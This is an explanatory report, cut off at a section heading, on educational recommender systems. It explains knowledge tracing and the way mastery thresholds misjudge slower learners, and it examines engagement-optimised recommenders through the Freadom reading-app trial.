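# Educational recommender systems: engagement, fairness, learner wellbeing and assurance

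## What an educational recommender does

An educational recommender is software that selects an individual learner's next learning item or form of help, such as an exercise, story, video, course or hint. Publishers of school products rarely use the word "recommender" and tend to write of a "learning path" or "personalized instruction" instead. Educational recommenders belong to the same family as the systems that make suggestions on film and shopping sites. *Teacher-centric educational recommender systems in K12 practice* (Bhatt, Verbert and Van Den Noortgate, 2025) defines this family as tools that filter information by its relevance to each user.

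A hypothetical ten-year-old, Ruth, has twenty minutes of fractions practice on a school tablet. She gets 1/2 + 1/4 right, but answers 2/5 to 1/3 + 1/2 because she adds the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together. The program logs that her answer was wrong, that she took eleven seconds and that she didn't open the hint. It then updates its learner model, which is its running estimate of what she knows or prefers, by lowering its estimate of her skill at adding fractions with different denominators. Many programs do this by knowledge tracing, which uses a learner's right and wrong answers to estimate whether they have a skill.

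Next the program scores the items it could show Ruth. The score is a prediction of the objective, the quantity that the designers built the system to maximise. Suppose there are only two items, an easy game about halves and quarters and a worked example of the kind of sum she just got wrong. Suppose also that she has a 95% chance of finishing the game, which would add nothing to her mark on a test next week, and an 80% chance of finishing the worked example, which would add two points. With the same learner model, the program would show her the game if the objective were completions and the worked example if it were her test mark.

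The selection policy is the rule that uses the learner model to choose an item. The simplest policy picks the top-scoring item, while some policies occasionally pick a lower-ranked one to collect data on it. Ruth sees the item and either works on it or skips through it, and the system logs her response as new data.

Because of this loop, the log contains responses only to items that the program selected. If the model underestimates Ruth's ability and the policy therefore never offers her a hard problem, she cannot give the answer that would correct the estimate.

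Commercial products often run some parts of this loop more frequently than others. According to the Center for Education Efficacy, Excellence, and Equity (2024), i-Ready, a widely used American program for reading and mathematics, starts with a diagnostic test and uses the results to set a personal path of online lessons. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, a survey by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), separates estimating ability from recommending resources. It divides recommendation into picking a single resource, generating an ordered path, and arranging whole units of a curriculum.

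### What the software selects, and who can refuse it

In primary and secondary schools, recommenders mainly select exercises, according to Bhatt and colleagues, and most give their recommendations directly to the pupil. Even within one product, either the software or the teacher can choose the work. MDRC (2023), an American research organisation, describes two ways of using i-Ready with pupils who need to catch up. In "My Path", the software starts at the most basic skill the pupil has not finished learning and works up through every prerequisite. With "Teacher-Assigned Lessons", the pupil gets a playlist tied to the topic the class is currently studying. Two pupils with the same diagnostic result may therefore spend the term on quite different work, one on material from several grades below and the other on material close to what the rest of the class is studying.

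Pupils have little say in which lessons they get. *i-Ready*, a school district's guide to the program, tells families that children can review lessons at any point but cannot skip ahead. Teachers have more power. *Adjusting students' lesson placement*, a help page for i-Ready teachers, says they can move a pupil up or down but urges them to look at other evidence first, since a surprising placement may be correct. Imagine Learning's *Understanding how Imagine MyPath adapts to student performance* says that in this rival program a teacher's manual placement overrides the software's, but can be no more than three grades above the pupil's enrolled grade. A pupil whom the teacher moves up must first pass a condensed set of lessons covering the gap. A bored pupil can still guess, click through or stop working, but the software will record this as data about what she knows.

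Readings and videos often reach pupils through a teacher. Bhatt and colleagues built a recommender for a learning portal in Flanders whose library includes games, videos, audio files and websites as well as exercises. It suggests materials to teachers, who can ignore any of them and arrange the others into a sequence for the class. The teachers in the study mostly used it to build new lessons and seldom adapted the lessons it suggested. Bhatt and colleagues place such arrangements on Inge Molenaar's scale, which runs from full teacher control to full automation. In the middle, the software controls some of the work while the teacher monitors. Near the automated end, the teacher only receives alerts or checks particular choices.

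Systems that recommend whole courses are used mostly by universities and online platforms, where students are older and direct more of their own learning. These students can usually ignore a recommendation without losing anything.

A chatbot tutor selects the kind of help to give rather than an item from a catalogue. The learner types a question, and a language model writes a hint, the next step, an explanation or the finished answer. The learner has a great deal of control, including over which chatbot to open. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND, in which 62% of American students from middle school to college used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May. K-12 Dive reported from the same research that only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permits it. Much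 of this help therefore comes from tools that no school chose for the purpose.

### How the software matches items to learners

Collaborative filtering recommends what similar learners have used. Suppose Ruth has completed four exercises, Omar has completed the same four and a fifth, and Lena has completed one of Ruth's four and five others. A simple measure of similarity is the number of exercises both learners have completed divided by the number that at least one of them has completed. Ruth and Omar score 4/5, or 0.8, while Ruth and Lena score 1/9, or about 0.11, so the system recommends Omar's fifth exercise to Ruth. The method needs a large record of who used what but no information about what the exercises teach. It has no data to work from when a pupil or an exercise is new. Omar's completing the exercise is also no evidence that he learned anything from it, a weakness that matters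 more in a school than in a shop.

Content-based filtering recommends items by comparing their descriptions. If Ruth has finished a story about volcanoes at her reading level, the software looks for another text with a similar topic and level. Bhatt and colleagues describe a system that infers a text's topics from its words and recommends texts similar to those the user has already read. This method can recommend a new item once a person or software has described it. But similarity is a poor guide to progress, because a text very similar to the last one may teach the learner little.

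Knowledge-based methods use facts about the subject, especially which skills depend on which. For example, a curriculum expert records that equivalent fractions come before adding fractions with different denominators, and the software offers only topics whose prerequisites the learner seems to know. McGraw Hill's *ALEKS*, a program used mainly for mathematics, automatically loads the topics a student is "Ready to Learn" from easiest to hardest, giving priority to any goals the class has set. These methods need a map of the subject and some test of the learner, but they don't need data from earlier users, so they work even for the first pupil. However, an error in the map affects every pupil who reaches that part of it.

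Working systems combine these methods. The Flemish recommender used records of which activities and sequences pupils had started, along with each pupil's school and each item's grade level, subject, type and duration. Its designers treated a start as indirect information about a pupil's interests, motivation or performance. That is a reasonable guess when pupils choose among several assignments, but a pupil may also start an activity because the teacher said to.

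### From cognitive tutors to language models

Knowledge-based selection came first. In the 1980s the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built "cognitive tutors", partly to test Anderson's theory of how people acquire skills. One taught geometry proofs to high school students and another taught the programming language LISP. These programs split a skill into small rules, sometimes several hundred, and checked each step of a student's work against them. After each step they updated the probability that the student had learned the relevant rule, and kept setting problems that needed it until the probability reached 95%. That figure is the usual mastery threshold, the point at which a system stops practice on a skill. An algebra tutor from the same group was in 75 American schools by 1999, and a spin-off company, Carnegie Learning, still sells its successors.

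Web platforms such as ALEKS and i-Ready later brought the same basic idea to far more pupils. Public chatbots arrived in late 2022. RAND (2024) found that by the 2023–24 school year, most of the American teachers who used AI for teaching used learning platforms, adaptive systems and chatbots every week. Publishers have since begun to combine adaptive platforms with chatbots. EdReports (2026), which reviews school curricula, describes AI spreading through both core and supplementary materials, where it now generates and recommends content as well as adapting it.

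Educational recommenders are used on a large scale, though it is hard to measure. Curriculum Associates, the publisher of i-Ready, says it has more than 17 million American student users. McGraw Hill reported over 7.5 million active users of its eight AI learning tools in 2026. These are the companies' own totals, and they do not separate pupils whose next lesson the software picks from pupils whose teacher picks it.

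About 80% of American pupils use computers or tablets at school, up from about 50% before the pandemic, and one teacher in three must use mostly or entirely digital materials, according to RAND's *As Classrooms Go Digital, Are Educators Ready?* (2026). The best international figures come from PISA, the test and questionnaire that the OECD gives to 15-year-olds. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same study, reports that 14% said they never or almost never use chatbots for schoolwork, and that students spent an average of 1.7 hours of the school day learning on digital devices.

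However, time on devices has fallen a little since 2022, according to OECD figures. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of AI tools for the school year, Los Angeles for all students and New York City for those in elementary and middle school.

### How education differs from entertainment

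Ruth is ten, and she cannot turn off an educational recommender that chooses badly, because the program is her maths lesson. The harm can also last longer than the evening a viewer loses to a bad film recommendation. Yu and colleagues note that learners using these systems are typically minors and that the effects of educational decisions accumulate over years. If the program gives Ruth a month of needless review, she starts the next unit a month behind, and the program then bases its next recommendations on her weaker answers in that unit.

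An educational recommender also gets worse feedback than a film recommender. Films are meant to be enjoyed, and a viewer knows by the end whether she enjoyed one. The benefit of a fractions lesson may not appear until the learner starts algebra, long after the system has logged the session as a success or a failure. The learner can't reliably report that benefit on the day either. Rereading a page feels smooth and a quiz on it feels like failing, but learners usually remember more a week later if they took the quiz. A system that relies on what learners pick, finish or rate highly will therefore tend to favour rereading. Even willing use may be weak evidence that learners approve of a tool. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) found that use of AI and the belief that it harms critical thinking rose together.

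The criteria used to evaluate entertainment recommenders therefore transfer badly to education. Designers of film and music recommenders value variety and pleasant surprise, but the Flemish teachers cared much less about either. They wanted suggestions that fitted the subject and level and saved them work.

### Reading a result about learning

A learning gain is an improvement in what a learner can do, measured by an unassisted test, which the learner takes without access to the tool under evaluation. Scores inside the program cannot show a learning gain on their own. Ruth scored 80% on the tablet with the help of hints, and if the software adjusts difficulty to keep pupils at about 80%, she will get that score whether or not she is learning.

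Ruth would also have learned something from ordinary lessons, so the software's effect has to be measured against comparable pupils who did not use it. Such pupils are hard to find. Curriculum Associates cites more than 50 studies with better results among students who use i-Ready as recommended, but pupils who manage the recommended use may be more diligent, or better supervised, than those who do not.

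Researchers report such differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average:

effect in SD = (average score with the software − average score without it) ÷ SD of scores

If the groups average 63 and 60 on a test with an SD of 15, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. When scores are normally distributed, an effect of that size would lift a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 SD would lift the pupil to about the 69th.

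An effect of 0.2 SD is often larger than it sounds. The OECD equates 20 PISA points with roughly a year of schooling, and the PISA scale has an SD of about 100 points, so for a 15-year-old 0.2 SD is about a year's progress. Young children improve much faster, so at age seven 0.2 SD might be only a few months' progress. The size of an SD also depends on who takes the test. A three-point gain is 0.2 SD when the SD is 15, but 0.3 SD in a selective school where scores vary less and the SD is 10. Effects also tend to be larger on tests that closely resemble the software's own exercises than on general examinations, so an effect in SD is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

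## How the system estimates what a learner knows, and whom it misjudges

When Ruth gets four fraction sums right in a row, the program has to work out whether she has the skill or has guessed well. The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It is still the form of knowledge tracing that tutoring systems use most, according to *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024). The method reduces each skill to four numbers, so it is possible to calculate which learners it will misjudge, and by how much.

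### Bayesian knowledge tracing, step by step

The method assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it, and that she never forgets a skill she has learned. Its four numbers are all probabilities:

- **Already known (L₀):** she has the skill before the first exercise.
- **Learned per attempt (T):** she lacks the skill but picks it up from one exercise.
- **Guess (G):** she lacks the skill but answers correctly.
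- **Slip (S):** she has the skill but answers wrongly.

Developers estimate these numbers from past learners' answers. For each new learner, the software keeps a running probability L that she has the skill, starting at L₀. After every answer it first weighs the answer as evidence, using Bayes' rule:

after a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) ÷ [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer: L′ = LS ÷ [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

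It then adds the chance that she learned the skill from the exercise itself:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Practice stops when L reaches the mastery threshold, which is 0.95 in the Lynnette tutoring system that *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) takes as its model.

The system misjudges learners when the four numbers describe an average learner whom few real learners resemble. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow and fast learners who differed only in their chance of learning from an exercise. They generated answers from 200 students, each equally likely to be slow or fast, and fitted a single model to all the answers.

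| | Already known | Learned per attempt | Guess | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fast learner | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model fitted to the mixture | 0.071 | 0.096 | 0.209 | 0.203 |

Suppose the program uses the mixed model and Ruth's first answer is correct. The evidence step gives

L′ = (0.071 × 0.797) ÷ (0.071 × 0.797 + 0.929 × 0.209) = 0.0566 ÷ 0.2507 = 0.226

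and the learning step gives 0.226 + 0.774 × 0.096 = 0.300. Repeating the calculation for three more correct answers, and doing the same with the true numbers for slow and fast learners, produces the following estimates.

| Correct answers in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model | 0.300 | 0.657 | 0.891 | 0.972 |
| True model of a slow learner | 0.050 | 0.215 | 0.547 | 0.837 |
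| True model of a fast learner | 0.300 | 0.742 | 0.944 | 0.990 |

The program therefore stops after the fourth answer. If Ruth is a slow learner, the real probability that she has the skill is 0.837, so about one in six slow learners with her record would move on without it. Under the mixed model, the estimated risk is about one in 36. One more correct answer would have raised the real probability for a slow learner to 0.956.

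Wrong answers lower the estimate less than one might expect. Had Ruth missed the fourth sum, the mixed model's estimate would have dropped only from 0.891 to 0.708, because the model allows for slips. A wrong answer to the first sum raises the estimate from 0.071 to 0.113. The answer is evidence that she lacks the skill, but the model adds nearly ten percentage points for what she may have learned by trying.

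### How often slow learners move on too soon

Doroudi and Brunskill then tested several stopping rules on 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast simulated learners. Surplus exercises are those a learner does after acquiring the skill.

| Stopping rule | Slow learners passed without the skill | Fast learners passed without the skill | Average surplus exercises, slow / fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model, threshold 0.95 | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
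| True model for each group, threshold 0.95 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

A threshold of 0.95 allows an error rate of about 5%. Under the mixed model, the error rate is close to that for slow learners and much lower for fast learners. Using the right model for each group almost removes the gap, partly by giving fast learners less practice, which leaves slightly more of them without the skill.

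Counting correct answers in a row is a popular alternative because it needs no statistics. ASSISTments, an online maths platform, has required three in a row, and Khan Academy has used similar rules. Such a rule still treats all learners alike. If a learner who lacks the skill has a 20% chance of guessing each answer, the chance of guessing three in a row is 0.8%. The average slow learner needs 20 exercises to acquire the skill and the average fast learner just over three, so the slow learner has far more opportunities for a lucky run. Requiring five in a row makes lucky runs very rare and nearly closes the gap between slow and fast learners, but it roughly doubles the practice all learners do after acquiring the skill. It is also not obvious in advance how long the run should be. Khan Academy found that even after ten correct answers in a row, learners who had needed more problems to reach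 that run were more likely to miss the next question.

In the simulation, adaptive practice was unfair to slow learners, but giving every learner the same number of exercises was much more unfair to them. A fixed number would have to include about 46 surplus exercises per learner to make the gap as small as the mixed model does.

Corbett and Anderson had noticed the same pattern among real students when they introduced the method. Students who made many errors got more practice than others but less than they needed, and did worse on the final test than the model predicted. Students who made few errors got more practice than they needed. Corbett and Anderson adjusted the four numbers for each student, which improved the predictions. But in later experiments, weaker students still tended to score lower on the final test, even though the model estimated that nearly everyone had reached mastery.

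### When the theory of learning is wrong

Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that the remaining gap could arise because skills do not switch from absent to present. They simulated learners who improve gradually, using the additive factors model, in which every exercise slightly raises the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct on exercise i) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ + γi))

Here θ is the learner's starting level and γ is her learning rate, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. Starting levels averaged −2, which corresponds to about a 12% chance of a correct answer.

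Bayesian knowledge tracing handled these learners badly. When learners first counted as having mastered the skill under the mixed model, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group lowered these figures to 45% and 56%, which left the gap at 11 percentage points. Because the model treats a skill as either mastered or not, it can account for a half-skilled learner's errors only as slips, meaning mistakes on a skill the learner has mastered. The fitted slip rates were between 0.41 and 0.45, high enough that a learner who gets half the questions wrong can be classified as having mastered the skill.

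Requiring five correct answers in a row did better, at 67% and 76%, but hardly narrowed the gap. Tracking these learners with the additive factors model itself closed it, taking both groups to about 96%, but slow learners needed more practice to get there. By the formula above, a slow learner with an average start reaches a 95% chance of success after about 100 exercises, against about 50 for a fast learner. The additive factors model also left very few all-or-nothing learners without the skill (0.2% of slow and 0.02% of fast ones), though it gave the slow ones an average of 19 more exercises than they needed.

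A developer who doesn't know how a skill develops therefore can't make the system fair just by fitting it separately to each group. The developer also needs a separate test to detect the problem, because the mastery estimate relies on the same faulty theory.

### A tutor that adapts to each learner

Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable if different groups end up with the same knowledge, however long it takes. Almost any system could meet that definition by assigning enormous amounts of practice. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) adds the learner's time to the definition. A tutoring system is equitable for a student if she learns every skill in the course and no other way of choosing her exercises would teach her them all in fewer exercises on average. The system is equitable overall if this holds for every student.

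No real system can meet that standard, because it would have to know from the first exercise how each student learns. The standard is more useful for comparing tutors. If two tutors teach the same skills and one never needs more exercises than the other for any student, that one is more equitable. The definition also rules out using a fixed model of the average learner for a varied class.

Their alternative keeps several candidate sets of the four numbers and works out which set best explains the learner's answers so far. Its estimate that she has a skill is a weighted average:

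P(has the skill) = sum over candidates of P(has the skill, if the candidate is right) × P(candidate is right)

Suppose a new learner is equally likely to be slow or fast and gets her first four exercises right. A fast learner is about 4.7 times as likely as a slow one to do that, so the weights become 82% fast and 18% slow. With the estimates from the table above, the weighted average is 0.82 × 0.990 + 0.18 × 0.837, or about 0.96, and practice stops. So on a first skill, the method makes the same mistake with a slow learner as the mixed model does. Its advantage comes on the next skill, because it carries over its estimate of her speed.

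The simulations fit this account. With one skill to teach, the adaptive model did about as well as the mixed one. With 20 skills, it matched the results of knowing each learner's type from the start.

| Model, 20 skills | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 94.5% of skills in 467 exercises | 99.7% in 170 |
| Adaptive | 96.7% in 493 | 96.7% in 120 |
| True model for each group | 97.6% in 493 | 97.2% in 121 |

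Most of the benefit went to the fast learners, who needed 50 fewer exercises. The slow learners gained about two percentage points, less than half a skill out of 20, but did 26 more exercises. The adaptive model also worked reasonably well for a medium-speed learner for whom it had no candidate, teaching 94% of the skills in 168 exercises, compared with 98% in 184 for the correct model.

However, the experiment's conditions favoured the method. The simulated learners learned in the all-or-nothing way it assumes, so the experiment did not test it on Doroudi and Brunskill's gradual learners. The method also assumes that a student learns every skill at the same speed. It would misjudge a pupil who is quick at arithmetic and slow at geometry, because it would apply the speed estimated in one subject to the other.

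### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal teaching

Researchers usually check a learner model for bias by comparing how well it predicts whether learners in different groups will answer correctly. The standard score is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

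Tschiatschek and colleagues constructed an example in which comparing a model's AUC across groups gives the wrong answer about fairness. One group had a 10% chance of learning from each exercise and the other a 30% chance. The slower group also guessed correctly more often. A model set to a 65% chance of learning for everyone appeared fair because its AUC was almost the same for both groups, at 0.672 and 0.673. When this model controlled practice, the slower group learned 29% of the skills and the faster group 75%. Using the correct model for each group looked less fair, with AUCs of 0.739 and 0.671, but both groups learned 96% of the skills.

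AUC measures only how well a model orders its predictions, so it can miss errors in their level that affect who reaches a mastery threshold. If a model raises all its estimates for a group without changing their order, the group's AUC stays the same but more of its members pass the 0.95 threshold. The model that appeared fair overestimated learners' knowledge so much that it stopped after about three exercises per skill. With a 10% chance of learning at each attempt, three attempts give a 27% chance of learning the skill, close to the slower group's actual result.

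### Evidence from real pupils

Nobody can directly observe whether a pupil has a skill, so studies of real pupils mostly compare how well models predict their next answers. Zambrano and colleagues did this for 5,856 students in one American school district who used MATHia, Carnegie Learning's maths program. Bayesian knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.782 overall, and the widest gap between racial or ethnic groups was 0.017. It predicted the answers of English learners slightly better than those of other students. These results are reassuring about prediction, but as the example above shows, they guarantee little about teaching. They also may not carry over to newer products, since MATHia's developers have spent more than two decades adjusting content to suit the model.

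A closer look at the same program found errors in the direction that the simulations predict. *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (Stinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the weakest quarter of readers with everyone else among 8,549 students. The average size of the errors was about the same in both groups. But in 2021–22 the model overestimated the weaker readers' success rate (70.8% predicted, 68.7% actual) and underestimated the others' (75.2% predicted, 77.6% actual). Both predictions fell between the groups' actual rates, much as they did in Doroudi and Brunskill's mixed model. The errors were only about two percentage points, and were even smaller the following year.

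Averages over many skills can also hide large differences on particular ones. Predicted success differed between the two groups by less than one point for geometric transformations and by 26 points for applying exponents. The gap isn't necessarily an error, because weaker readers may really do worse on such questions, but it is unclear whether they are struggling with exponents or with the wording. Stinar and colleagues, some of whom work for Carnegie Learning, propose tracking reading as a separate skill on the steps that need it.

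Neural knowledge tracing replaces the four numbers with a neural network trained to predict a learner's next answer from all their previous answers. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 15.9 million answers from Eedi, a maths platform. For pupils eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, two British markers of poverty, the AUC was 1.8 to 2.3 points lower than for other pupils. The gap varied widely by skill, and on the worst skill it was five times the overall gap by the study's main measure. The study found little or no gender gap on Eedi. In Open University data, the models predicted women's answers less well than men's, but this gap disappeared when the researchers lowered the mark that counted as "correct" from 70 to 60, and returned when they lowered it to 40.

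The most accurate of the four models had the largest poverty gap. It was the only one to estimate the difficulty of individual questions, and removing that feature took away both its extra accuracy and its extra bias. Overall AUC rose by about four points while the gap widened by half a point, so this model almost certainly predicted poorer pupils' answers better than the other models did. Dang and colleagues' conclusion that the upgrade partly harms disadvantaged pupils therefore seems too strong.

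A more complex model doesn't always widen the gap either. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition*, compared a neural model with a simpler one on data from the language app Duolingo. The neural model had the smaller gap between developed and developing countries in two of three language courses, but they didn't test whether these small differences could be due to chance. Both Tang and Dang measured bias with ABROCA, the area between two groups' accuracy curves. Because ABROCA has a skewed distribution, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) develops a significance test for it.

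Standard corrections have done little so far. Dang and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to under-represented combinations of group and answer, and penalising the network when a second network could tell a pupil's group from the first network's internal state. Neither narrowed the gaps, except in one run that ruined the model's accuracy. Stinar and colleagues had no success with reweighting either. Yu and colleagues survey newer methods, including FairCD, which splits a student's estimated proficiency into biased and unbiased components. A model can also withhold its least certain predictions. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), neural models did this about equally often for girls and boys but more often for older pupils, probably because their questions were harder.

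So the real data support the simulations on the direction of some errors, but provide little evidence about their consequences. None of these studies measured how many pupils in each group moved on without the skill, and Dang and colleagues explicitly decline to claim harm to pupils without a study of the decisions themselves.

### Do real learners differ that much in speed?

Doroudi and Brunskill's fast learners are six times as likely as their slow learners to learn from an exercise, but real differences may be much smaller. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2023 analysis of 1.3 million practice attempts by Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues. In the 2023 analysis, a student a quarter of the way up the range of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, while one three-quarters of the way up needed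 about four. Students at the same two points in the range of learning speed needed eight and seven attempts.

In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same pattern among 7,161 users of their company's study app. But the typical student had practised only three skills. This kind of analysis pulls estimates for students with little data towards the average, which makes students look more alike than they are.

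Lee and colleagues found that the estimated variation in students' learning speed depends heavily on which attempts the analysis includes. It more than doubled in the typical dataset when they kept only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, while the estimated variation in starting knowledge barely changed. One likely reason is that tutoring programs stop giving exercises to students who reach mastery, so fast learners leave shorter records than slow learners.

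The simulated gap of 5.5% against 0.3% is therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism rather than an estimate for a real classroom. But the mechanism doesn't depend on speed alone. A model that starts every pupil at the average level will also overestimate those who begin with less knowledge, and real pupils clearly do differ in how much they know at the start.

### The same threshold can mean different things

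In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a 0.95 threshold applies to the probability that a learner has the skill, whereas a neural model usually estimates the probability that her next answer will be correct. If she has the skill but slips one time in five, that second probability is only 0.80, so she would never pass a 0.95 threshold under a neural model that estimated it accurately.

Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, used records from four sets of real learners to measure how the choice of model affects who passes a mastery threshold. On ASSISTments data, a threshold of 0.80 passed 89% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing and 11% under a neural model, where a case is one student's work on one skill. Some of that contrast may come from the poor fit of the Bayesian model, which predicted answers little better than chance (AUCs between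 0.51 and 0.57) and passed students after an average of 1.4 attempts. Even so, a company that replaces its learner model and keeps the old threshold could unintentionally change the progress of most of its pupils.

Stricter thresholds also worked less well than in the simulations. Simulated learners keep practising until they pass, so a higher threshold mainly means that more of them have the skill when they do. Real pupils run out of exercises or time, and some stay stuck on one skill. In Meng and colleagues' data, raising the threshold did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between students with strong and weak records. Where the gap did seem to narrow, this was partly because fewer weak students passed, which left a more select group to compare. In the most unequal setting, the strongest quarter of students passed 3.26 times as often as the weakest quarter.

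Developers can set limits on this when they choose a threshold. Meng and colleagues tried requiring that at least a quarter to a half of the weakest group's cases pass, and that the strongest group pass no more than 1.5 or 2 times as often. In 81% of the settings they examined, at least one threshold met these limits. They can't tell from their records whether pupils would learn more as a result. That would take an experiment that assigns thresholds at random. They cite one such experiment, published in 2025, in which a stricter mastery rule in ALEKS modestly improved what students retained, by amounts that varied between students and subjects.

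## When the system is built to maximise engagement

What Ruth should study next depends on the system's objective as well as on what she already knows. Many educational products choose items to maximise engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, completed lessons, sessions or minutes. Engagement is an easily measured proxy for learning, which is the outcome that matters.

### Why builders choose engagement

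Developers optimise for engagement mainly because they can measure it quickly. An app can log a finished lesson at once, while a learning gain takes a test to detect and may take months to appear. Duolingo runs A/B tests every day, giving random groups of users different versions of its app, and says on its blog that its formal studies of effectiveness don't help with these tests. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender of children's stories built around engagement because learning is hard to measure accurately and the results come back slowly.

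The number of tests makes slow measures even less practical. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. Few of these platforms are educational, but an app of Duolingo's size works in the same way and could not set an examination for every change to a button or a lesson.

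The other reason is revenue. Duolingo shows adverts to free users and sells subscriptions to the rest, so its income depends on people coming back. In a risk statement reproduced by Docoh, the company warned investors that a fall in engagement could significantly harm its revenue.

In the short run, though, a company can raise either revenue or engagement at the expense of the other. Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote in a letter to shareholders attached to the company's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) that extra adverts and prompts to subscribe had raised income per user but had probably slowed the growth in daily users. The company therefore gave up more than $50 million of expected sales to make the free version more pleasant. Sriram (2026), in *Duolingo’s soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast*, described this as putting engagement ahead of near-term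 revenue.

In his letter, von Ahn makes "teaching better" a priority alongside user growth, but growth is much easier to reward. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), the company set aside $11.4 million in one quarter for a staff bonus that depends on a target for daily users. Von Ahn called a 29% rise in daily users, to 64.9 million, evidence that prioritising teaching quality and growth was paying off. The rise is weak evidence of better teaching, because people may also come back to an app that has fewer adverts or is more fun.

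### The Freadom trial

The clearest test of a recommender built for engagement took place in Freadom, an Indian app for children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read English. The app offers short illustrated stories, most with a quiz. Editors used to choose the same stories for every child in a grade. Agrawal and colleagues kept that arrangement for a control group and personalised one section of the app, Recommended Story, for everyone else in the trial.

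They gave each encounter between a child and a story a score:

- 1.0 if the child finished the story
- 0.5 if she started it but did not finish
- 0.3 if she opened its description but did not start it
- 0 if she skipped it for another story

On this scale, opening ten descriptions and reading nothing earns as much as finishing three stories.

The recommender used a form of collaborative filtering called matrix factorisation, which predicts the score a child would earn on a story she has not yet seen:

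predicted score = σ(constant + child's usual level + story's popularity + match between child and story)

The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. To calculate the match, the model learns a short list of numbers for each child and each story from past use. Nobody labels these numbers, but the first number in each list, for example, might reflect how funny a story is and how much a child likes funny stories. The section then displayed the 15 stories with the highest predictions.

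The trial ran for two weeks in 2021. Because the method needs a record of each child's tastes, Agrawal and colleagues included only users with at least 60 earlier interactions, who made up about 15% of all users. They randomly assigned 7,750 of these users. The results cover the 3,023 who opened the app during the trial, of whom 525 viewed a story in the Recommended Story section.

| Average per user over two weeks | Editors' choice | Personalised | Change |
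|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement score, Recommended Story section | 0.28 | 0.45 | +60% |
| Engagement score, whole app | 3.79 | 4.32 | +14% |
| Stories finished, whole app | 1.89 | 2.25 | +19% |
| Estimated reading time, whole app | 12.7 minutes | 15.2 minutes | +20% |

These percentages describe small amounts of reading. The average child finished about a third of a story more in two weeks and read for an extra two and a half minutes. The gain within the section is statistically secure, with a standard error of 17 percentage points, but the 14% gain across the app has a standard error of 7 points, so it could plausibly be close to zero. Only about a third of that wider gain came from the personalised section. The rest came from sections the researchers had not changed, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in any of the popular ones. Good recommendations may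 have drawn children into reading elsewhere in the app, but chance could also explain part of the rise.

Children in the personalised group did not get further through each story on average. They tried more of them.

The gains went mainly to children who already used the app heavily. In the personalised section, the more active half of users gained 0.30 points each and the less active half 0.09. Taste mattered even more, with children who mostly read unpopular stories gaining 0.33 points and the others 0.04. Heavy users with mainstream tastes gained nothing. The editors were presumably already choosing well for the typical child.

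Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their trial did not measure learning. Their system favours stories a child is most likely to finish, which may not be the ones that teach her most. The researchers also could not see what the children gave up to read more. The company that runs Freadom assumes more reading on the app helps children reach their goals. That is plausible for a child who has few English books at home and reads a story instead of playing a game, but less so if the system raises completions by finding her easier stories.

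### How an engagement score can favour the wrong item

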